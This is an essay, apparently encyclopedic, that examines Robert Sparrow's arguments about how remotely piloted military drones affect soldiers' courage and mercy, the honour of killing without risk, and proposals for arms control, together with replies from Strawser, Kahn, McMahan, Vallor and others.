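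Later cases also mix duty with kindness. In June 2025 a Ukrainian pilot was about to strike a Russian soldier with a small attack drone when the man raised his hands, so the pilot escorted him to Ukrainian positions instead. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian troops capture Russian soldier using FPV drone* (2025) quotes the brigade describing this as a duty: the pilot "acted in line with humanitarian law". bne IntelliNews' *Turkmen soldier fighting for Russians surrenders to Ukrainian drone* (2026) reports that a crew dropped water and a hot water bottle to an exhausted man who had waved a white flag. The crew had to spare him, but the hot water bottle suggests that someone watching on a screen had noticed how cold he was.

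By contrast, Euromaidan Press' *Russian drone kills own soldier attempting to surrender to Ukraine* (2025) reports the Ukrainian military's accusation that a Russian drone operator deliberately killed a comrade who was surrendering.

Nearly all of these accounts come from the Ukrainian armed forces, which want Russian soldiers to surrender and have good reason to publicise the ones they spare. The cases show that operators can feel compassion for people they see only on a screen, but not how often they do, or whether it lasts over years of the work.

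### How far do the virtues have to change?

Rebera and Wood read Sparrow as arguing that the traditional virtues are becoming irrelevant to remote crews, so armed forces must radically rethink those virtues. They reject this view, which they call Reconception. They also reject Rebalancing, the view that rules should become the main guide for such crews, and attribute it to Neil Renic and Marcus Schulzke. Schulzke argues that rules make conduct more uniform and easier to check, and that safe crews have time to interpret the rules. Rebera and Wood reply that in hard cases rules need as much interpretation as virtues do. If a rule gives a clear answer where the virtues do not, they think people should suspect that the rule is misleading.

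They believe remote weapons disturb military ethics only modestly. Crews who are safe can think more carefully, so others should expect better decisions from them and excuse fewer mistakes. Training should concentrate on practical wisdom, the ability to notice what matters morally, weigh it and decide well. Crews also need to know when to trust their equipment and software. The old virtues need some adjustment, and stories like Anitin's can show soldiers how to apply them.

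This reading misses part of Sparrow's argument. In 2013 he urged caution about giving up the traditional virtues and did not propose replacements. He mainly claims that operators will struggle to acquire these virtues, which could be true even if they remain entirely relevant. Rebera and Wood show that loyalty and mercy have a place in remote warfare, but they don't show that operating drones teaches them. Time to think helps operators decide what to do, but does not by itself make them care about the person on the screen.

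Olsthoorn takes the idea of new virtues more seriously. He suggests that operators probably need virtues of restraint more than courage, loyalty or discipline, and that armed forces could find them among the four cardinal virtues of courage, wisdom, temperance and justice, of which military lists have usually included only courage. He adds that operators need clear rules, attention to consequences, and an understanding of how peer pressure, stress and lack of sleep affect people. He thinks such conditions may influence conduct more than character does. If he is right, giving tired crews more rest might protect civilians better than teaching them mercy.

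In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), the philosopher of technology Shannon Vallor gives Sparrow's worry about practice more support. She warns of "moral deskilling", the loss of moral skills that people no longer practise. Factory owners once made machinists' skills less valuable by installing automatic tools, and Vallor argues that soldiers may likewise lose the ability to make good decisions about force if machines make those decisions for them. Virtue requires moral skill, although someone with that skill can still know what is right and fail to do it. She doubts that reading about ethics or practising in a simulator can replace making real decisions.

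Vallor is mainly concerned with automated weapons, and she treats drones as the "leading edge" of the trend towards them. A supervisor with a fraction of a second to veto a machine's choice gets almost no practice in judgement, whereas a Reaper crew that studies a house for hours may get a great deal, unless other people do all the judging. Vallor accepts that a technology's effect on skill depends on how people use it, and that soldiers could improve their moral skills with better information about what is happening on the battlefield. A drone's camera can provide that kind of information.

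### How the loss could spread

Sparrow does not expect drones to replace soldiers on the ground. By 2013 the United States had mostly used them against enemies who could not shoot them down, jam them or attack their satellites, and he warned that they might do worse against a stronger opponent. The heavy Reaper losses in the 2026 war with Iran support this warning. Even against a weak enemy, a government that wants a lasting settlement usually has to occupy territory or win over the population, and drones can do little of either.

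Sparrow thinks this makes the worry more pressing rather than pointless. Many soldiers will still have to be brave, loyal and merciful, and if drones weaken these virtues throughout the armed forces, those soldiers will lack them when they are needed.

The loss could begin to spread if drone operators came to make up a large share of those who fight. This may happen once the public expects wars without casualties and pushes governments to use drones in more roles. Drones also let senior officers, and even politicians, follow a battle live from far away and give orders directly, which leaves commanders on the spot less room to use their own judgement. Sparrow adds that it may become harder to persuade people throughout the armed forces to aspire to the martial virtues when their leaders want war without risk.

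In 2015 Sparrow extended the argument to recruitment. If the public comes to believe that the armed forces no longer value martial courage, people who prize it may not join. Those who do serve will find courage harder to keep up without the public's support.

Armed forces might try to preserve the virtues through training, since soldiers spend most of their careers outside combat. Sparrow calls this "an uneasy compromise" when people are unlikely ever to use what they learn. Because armed forces exist to fight, officers will find it hard to justify exercises that do not help with fighting. Sparrow expects such training to erode, and at best to delay the loss of the virtues.

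This is plausible for drone units, but infantry soldiers train for years without seeing combat because they may have to fight one day. So training could decline among drone operators without declining among infantry, unless attitudes in the wider armed forces also change.

Sparrow predicts that the loss will spread, but he offers no measurements of it. The Pentagon's retreat over the Distinguished Warfare Medal counts against his prediction, because it suggests that physical courage had kept its special standing. Many drone crews in Ukraine also work near the front, so the share of people who are safe need not grow with the share who operate drones. Sparrow also cites Lee's account of drone crews developing a culture that values moral courage and psychologically difficult work.

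Sparrow's 2015 chapter adds another reason to care about the loss. A virtue is partly a way of seeing the world, so soldiers with martial courage may understand truths about war that other people miss. If such soldiers become rare, armed forces may lose knowledge of what war is like and what it does. He doesn't say what these truths are, but one might be how badly people judge and remember under fire, which an officer who has only watched battles on a screen could easily underestimate. Drone operators, though, may learn things that infantry soldiers don't, such as how a man they will later kill spends his evenings with his family.

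Rebera and Wood are more optimistic because the military virtues have survived many earlier changes in weaponry. A church council condemned crossbowmen and archers in 1139, but soldiers who used crossbows, and later rifles and aircraft, still showed courage and mercy. Sparrow granted in 2015 that military cultures had changed along with their weapons "without obvious catastrophe".

He has since suggested a reason to be careful with such histories. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discuss how attitudes to digital technology differ between generations. Sparrow points out that people may stop worrying about a technology because they have learned that the old fears were silly, or because they grew up with it and no longer notice what they have given up, even though the fears were right.

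## Does killing without risk count against drones?

An operator can study a man on a screen and kill him without giving him a chance to fire back. Many people feel this is dishonourable, however good the reason for the killing. Sparrow regards this feeling as the most fundamental challenge to the honour of drone crews. The operator's safety and the power of the cameras and missiles seem to make killing too easy to be honourable. He thinks the feeling is widespread and powerful, but "remarkably hard to unpack".

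Sparrow rejects unfairness as an explanation for why killing without risk might count against drones. Soldiers are not playing a game, and nothing obliges them to fight on even terms. People who believe in their cause should want to win quickly and lose few of their own soldiers. Commanders have a duty to protect their troops, and one of the best ways to do so is to send them into battle much stronger than the enemy. A commander who gave up that advantage out of chivalry would risk soldiers' lives for a symbolic gesture.

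The political philosopher Michael Walzer seemed to demand some risk when he wrote about NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999: "You can't kill unless you are prepared to die." In *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control*, the moral philosopher Jeff McMahan (2012) finds the passage obscure, but he largely agrees if Walzer meant that soldiers must not protect themselves by shifting the danger onto civilians. That principle rules out strikes that keep the crew safe at the expense of people on the ground, but not the use of drones in general.

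### Courage as a restraint on war

Sparrow suspects that the feeling that killing without risk is dishonourable reflects a worry about what happens in the long run if fighting no longer takes physical courage. When soldiers have to risk their lives, they will fight only for causes they believe are worth the risk. A weapon that removes the danger also removes this restraint, which makes it easier to start wars that nobody would have risked their life for. Sparrow admits that soldiers have often been wrong about which causes are worth the risk, but he asks how many more wars there would have been if fighting in them had taken no courage.

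This worry could justify restricting drones even if some drone strikes are right. The laws of war already forbid nerve gas and dum-dum bullets, which expand inside the body, although both would sometimes be useful. They also forbid firebombing a city's suburbs, although it might bring a quicker surrender. According to Sparrow, these methods are banned because allowing them, or letting each side judge case by case when to use them, would do more harm than good overall.

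The comparison shows that an army shouldn't necessarily have a weapon just because it is useful, but not that drones belong on the list. In his 2010 interview, Sparrow said he had seen no reason to think that robots cause unnecessary suffering in the way that nerve gas or dum-dum bullets arguably do. The case for restricting drones therefore has to rest on the claim that they lead to more wars.

Soldiers rarely choose their wars, so it is doubtful that their need for courage restrains governments. A soldier may go into battle for fear of prison, or out of loyalty to comrades, which Sparrow himself says armies depend on. The need for courage could still restrain a government indirectly, if people refused to enlist or an army lost the will to fight. Voters' reluctance to accept casualties, which Sparrow stresses in his 2015 chapter, restrains governments more directly.

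The worry that drones will make future wars more likely is easier to believe, but it depends on the public's fear of losing soldiers rather than on the soldiers' courage. Better field hospitals could weaken the same restraint by saving more of the wounded, and nobody thinks field hospitals are dishonourable. The worry also doesn't explain why a single killing by drone can seem dishonourable in a war that would have happened anyway. Sparrow may have found a good reason to worry about drones without explaining, as he set out to, why killing with them seems dishonourable.

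Sparrow does not conclude that using drones is wrong. He allows that morality may even require an army to seek the greatest possible advantage, although there may be little honour in the victory. This is hard to reconcile with his definition of a sense of honour as a concern for living up to one's ideals. A crew that uses a drone because that is the right thing to do, and takes care to spare civilians, is living up to the ideals of the warrior code. The honour it lacks is the kind that people give to those who have risked their lives.

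### Strawser's duty to use drones

Bradley Jay Strawser, who edited the book in which Sparrow's 2013 chapter appeared, argued for a duty to use drones in "Moral Predators" (2010). He relies on his principle of unnecessary risk, according to which it is wrong to order people to risk their lives for a good end if a safer method would achieve it just as well. So if a strike is justified and a drone can carry it out as well as a crewed aircraft, the commander should send the drone.

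The duty applies only under those conditions. First Things' *Drone Use Is (or at least can be) Moral* quotes Strawser's later summary that drones "can be a morally preferable weapon of war" if they are more discriminating than weapons that are less precise and put their operators at greater risk. Strawser does not defend strikes that are unjust to begin with, or drones that kill more civilians than the alternative.

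Sparrow agrees with much of this. In the interview, he said that using a Predator "will often be ethically mandated" if the alternative would put a person in danger. He gave attacks on enemy air defences as a possible example. A commander who sent a pilot against an anti-aircraft battery that a drone could have destroyed would have to explain to the pilot's family why the risk was necessary. Sparrow added that the robot must be able to do the job and that no other moral consideration may count decisively against using it.

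Strawser does not think the danger of more wars is such a consideration. He accepts that drones might make it easier for states to go to war, and so make unjust wars more likely. But he argues that people know too little about the future to put soldiers in needless danger because of a prediction like this. As Sparrow reports, Strawser also objects that, by the same argument, states would have to give up any weapon that makes them much stronger than their enemies.

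Sparrow answers in a note that this objection confuses arms control with one state disarming alone. A state that gives up a weapon by itself may leave its soldiers exposed to enemies who keep theirs, but rival states that give it up together avoid that disadvantage. Sparrow adds that states have long limited weapons on the grounds that those weapons make war more likely, and that judging whether a weapon does so is not especially difficult or controversial. It may also make sense to restrict a new weapon while leaving equally dangerous old ones alone, because states are more likely to agree on limits before they have built up their arsenals.

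This is a good answer to the objection about disarming alone. It also leaves Strawser's duty largely intact for a commander who has a drone and no treaty forbidding its use, because sending a pilot into danger on one mission would do almost nothing to prevent the next war. The two philosophers mainly disagree about whether states should have these weapons, and Sparrow had already said in 2010 that it may be wrong to develop a weapon even if it would be right to use it once it exists. His point about new weapons is weaker now than it was in 2013, because many armies have come to depend on drones.

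### Limiting the weapons and refusing the money

Sparrow argued for a treaty in *Predators or Plowshares?* (2009). His main worries were that governments would go to war more readily if they believed they could avoid casualties, and that drones could start a war by accident. He did not base his case on killing from a distance, which people already tolerate from battleships and B-52s.

The second danger comes from how long drones can stay in the air. Their crews work in shifts, so a state could keep armed drones permanently just outside a rival's airspace. If they seemed about to attack, the rival would have very little time to check whether the threat was real, and would be under pressure to mobilise at once. It might also send its own drones to follow the first group, ready to destroy them. A collision or a misunderstanding could then set off a war that neither side wanted.

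Sparrow therefore proposed limits on how far armed drones can fly and how long they can stay in the air. If states would not accept that, they could agree to keep such drones away from one another's borders in peacetime. At the very least, they should limit the destructive power of the weapons that long-range drones carry. In the interview he suggested starting with agreements between two rivals, or within a region, and widening them later.

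Sparrow expected such agreements to be hard to reach and harder to check. Research on robots that play football or search for survivors can help to build weapons, so a ban on military research might cover the work of half a university's engineering department. Inspectors could examine two aircraft that look identical without knowing that one has much more capable software. Engineers could develop that software in a simulation and install it later. He notes that similar problems arise with the treaties on chemical and biological weapons and are managed to some extent.

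The United States also had little reason to negotiate in 2009, because it was far ahead. Sparrow predicted that rivals might catch up over the next two or three decades, and that Americans would see the problem differently once someone else's drones were circling off their coast. Armed drones have spread quickly since then. But limits on range and endurance would not affect most of the small drones in Ukraine, which fly short missions near the front. Sparrow designed his proposals for aircraft like the Reaper, which also best fit his worry about war without risk.

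Sparrow next appealed to engineers. *"Just Say No" to Drones* (2012) compares military money to a drug that is easy to get, tempting to try and hard to give up. He argues that the money becomes more attractive when other jobs are scarce, and that people who come to rely on it suffer morally and psychologically. According to Lab Online, he also held that engineers cannot entirely separate the ethics of building a weapon from the ethics of the wars that governments fight with it. He considered the invasions and occupations of Iraq and Afghanistan immoral.

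An engineer who refuses military funding may lose a doctoral place or a career, so Sparrow addressed his appeal mainly to the profession and hoped it would support those who refuse. The appeal depends partly on his view of the wars of the time. He said the ethics of building military robots was seriously in question if the robots were killing people overseas in unjust wars rather than defending the homeland. An engineer building drones to defend Ukraine against invasion could accept that reasoning and keep working.

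### Do drones make governments readier to fight?

Sparrow thought the American use of Predators in Pakistan and northern Africa had already shown the answer by 2010. The strikes in Pakistan are a plausible example, because sending in aircrew or ground troops would have been much riskier. But we cannot tell from them what the United States would have done without drones. It might have left the targets alone, or used cruise missiles or special forces.

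Walzer (2016), in *Just & Unjust Targeted Killing & Drone Warfare*, supports part of Sparrow's worry. He argues that because drones carry little military or political risk, governments are tempted to use them more and more and to relax the rules for using them. He thinks the United States relaxed its rules by presidential decision, without public debate. If he is right, drones can do harm by making governments less careful in the wars they are already fighting, even if they don't start new ones.

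Governments can also avoid casualties in other ways. The Brooklyn Rail (2016) traces the idea of riskless warfare to NATO's intervention in the Balkans, where pilots flew too high for forces on the ground to threaten them. E-International Relations' *The Remote Warfare Paradox* describes a wider move away from sending large numbers of troops. Besides drones and air strikes, Western governments use special forces and private contractors, and they train local soldiers to do the fighting and dying. This suggests that fear of casualties influences democracies, as Sparrow says. It also suggests that some governments might respond to a treaty on drones by paying other people to take the risks, rather than by becoming more peaceful.

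Drones may sometimes make it easier to avoid escalating a conflict. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump ordered a strike in return. According to the New Statesman, he called it off because killing perhaps 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of one drone. He would have found it harder to hold back if the aircraft had carried a crew. But the United States might also have been more reluctant to send a crew so close to Iran. So the lack of a crew could make a clash more likely but also less likely to grow into a war.

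These cases and judgements make it plausible that drones increase the use of force, but they do not measure the effect. To measure it, researchers would have to compare similar crises in which governments did and did not have drones. Sparrow is right that arms control has often relied on such judgements, but he is too quick to say that they are not especially difficult.

Even if drones lead to more wars, some of those wars may be justified. McMahan points out that safer weapons could make governments more willing to intervene against mass killing, which they often fail to do because their own citizens don't want to die for strangers, but could also make aggression more tempting. He thinks risk-free weapons are simply good when used by people fighting a just war, but that nobody can ensure only those people have them. Sparrow therefore also has to claim that drones will encourage more bad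 wars than good ones. His opinion of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan suggests why he would expect that.

### Kahn's paradox

The legal scholar Paul Kahn has a different objection to war without risk. In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), he argues that a side that faces no danger may lose its moral right to kill enemy soldiers. This objection does not depend on how many wars riskless warfare causes.

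Kahn starts from the idea that ordinary soldiers are morally innocent, because they choose neither their wars nor whether to fight in them. As McMahan sets out his argument, killing them is still permissible because soldiers on each side endanger those on the other, and all of them may defend themselves and their comrades. The right to kill comes from this shared danger, not from the justice of either side's cause. If one side makes itself completely safe, its soldiers have nobody to defend themselves against. Kahn concludes that such a war has to become policing, with different rules about when to use force and different institutions to control that decision.

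In 2010 Sparrow called riskless warfare the most important ethical issue about military robots, and said footage of drone strikes "looks a lot like shooting fish in a barrel". If a Taliban fighter cannot reach any American, why is he a legitimate target when an unarmed supporter who also wishes Americans dead is not? Police officers must take much more care than soldiers to protect bystanders, and they cannot shoot people merely for belonging to the other side.

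Even then, Sparrow doubted that the argument could rest on danger alone. Soldiers may normally attack sleeping enemies, who threaten nobody until they wake up. Still, he thought there was a difference between an enemy who might attack tomorrow and one who wants to attack but lacks the means, and he was trying to work out what it was.

Kahn's argument is also less about the safety of each drone crew than about a state that fights with drones alone and has nobody within the enemy's reach. Under his argument, soldiers may defend their comrades, so a Reaper crew in Nevada could fire at fighters who were attacking American troops in Afghanistan.

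McMahan thinks the argument fails because it would rule out too much. Suppose an army is massacring a defenceless minority in its own country, and another state sends soldiers to stop it. Those soldiers are in no danger until they intervene, so they could not claim self-defence if they fired first, whatever weapons they used. The argument would even make it wrong to stop the killers as long as they ignored the rescuers. Kahn tries to allow intervention where both sides are already using force, but that doesn't help victims who cannot fight back. McMahan concludes that whether soldiers may kill in a war must depend partly on its aims.

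This is a strong objection, and Rebera and Wood note that there are other accounts of why killing in war can be justified. On one account, people who are responsible for a threat of wrongful harm can lose their right not to be killed. A drone operator who stops a massacre may then kill as rightfully as a soldier on the ground. But an operator on the unjust side has no such right and would not gain it by taking more risks.

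In *Uninhabited aerial vehicles and the asymmetry objection* (2012), a reply to Strawser, Jai Galliott tries to defend part of the worry about killing without risk. He argues that if one side becomes strong enough compared with the other, it may no longer be justified in going to war, and some kind of policing may be its only option. His objection is to the government's decision to fight rather than the soldier's right to kill.

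Sparrow returned to Kahn in "Riskless Warfare Revisited" (2021), which discusses two of Kahn's papers on air power that predate the age of drone warfare. According to Chantal Lavallée's book review (2021), Sparrow concludes that Kahn's central argument was mistaken but that the analysis is still inspiring for the debate on drones.

Neil Renic, a scholar of the ethics of war, takes mutual risk more seriously. His book *Asymmetric Killing* (2020) examines "radical asymmetry", his term for conflicts in which one side faces almost no physical risk anywhere. According to IFSH's *Asymmetric Killing*, he asks whether violence can become so one-sided that it loses its moral basis, and compares American drone-only campaigns with older cases involving snipers and crewed bombers. A hidden sniper may be temporarily safe while the rest of his army remains at risk. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Asymmetric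 Killing* calls the book thoughtful but accuses Renic of confusing asymmetry with moral wrongness. Sparrow's argument about courage avoids that charge because he does not say that one-sided killing is wrong in itself.

### Are the virtues worth more than lives?

Near the end of his 2013 chapter, Sparrow raises the hardest objection to his project by asking why anyone should mind that drones leave less room for courage or mercy if they save the lives of soldiers and civilians. A soldier might gladly give up the martial virtues to avoid losing both legs to a roadside bomb. A family living near the fighting might prefer a careful technician with an accurate missile to a brave pilot with a less accurate one.

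Sparrow admits that this has some force, and that giving up the virtues for better weapons might reduce the evils of war. Whether drones save civilians is more complicated because, as he points out, the count has to include people who die in attacks that a government would not have launched without drones. Suppose a drone strike kills two civilians on average and a bomber would have killed four. If the government carries out three times as many strikes because no pilot is in danger, six civilians die instead of four.

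Sparrow's main reply is that the warrior codes, which armed forces have developed over many years and conflicts, "reduce the horror of war and tame the worst excesses of young men" sent to kill strangers. He thinks that before giving up the warrior virtues, people should be very confident that whatever replaces them will work as well. He expects soldiers to keep needing these virtues, so he regards the growing use of drones as a possibly "dangerous experiment".

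This is a good reason for an army to care about the character of soldiers who will patrol villages and guard prisoners. It is a weaker reason to keep those soldiers in danger when a drone could do the job, because an army might use drones and still teach its infantry restraint. Sparrow's reply holds only if the loss spreads from drone crews to everyone else and the old codes prevent as many atrocities as he believes. If both are true, better weapons could save lives in one place while soldiers behave worse in another.

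Sparrow leaves open both that comparison and whether using drones is ethical. He suggests that the danger to the virtues could be the start of a longer argument for reconsidering the enthusiasm for drones. He also concedes that it sounds paradoxical, if not implausible, to hold back an effective weapon because it leaves soldiers with less need to be brave.
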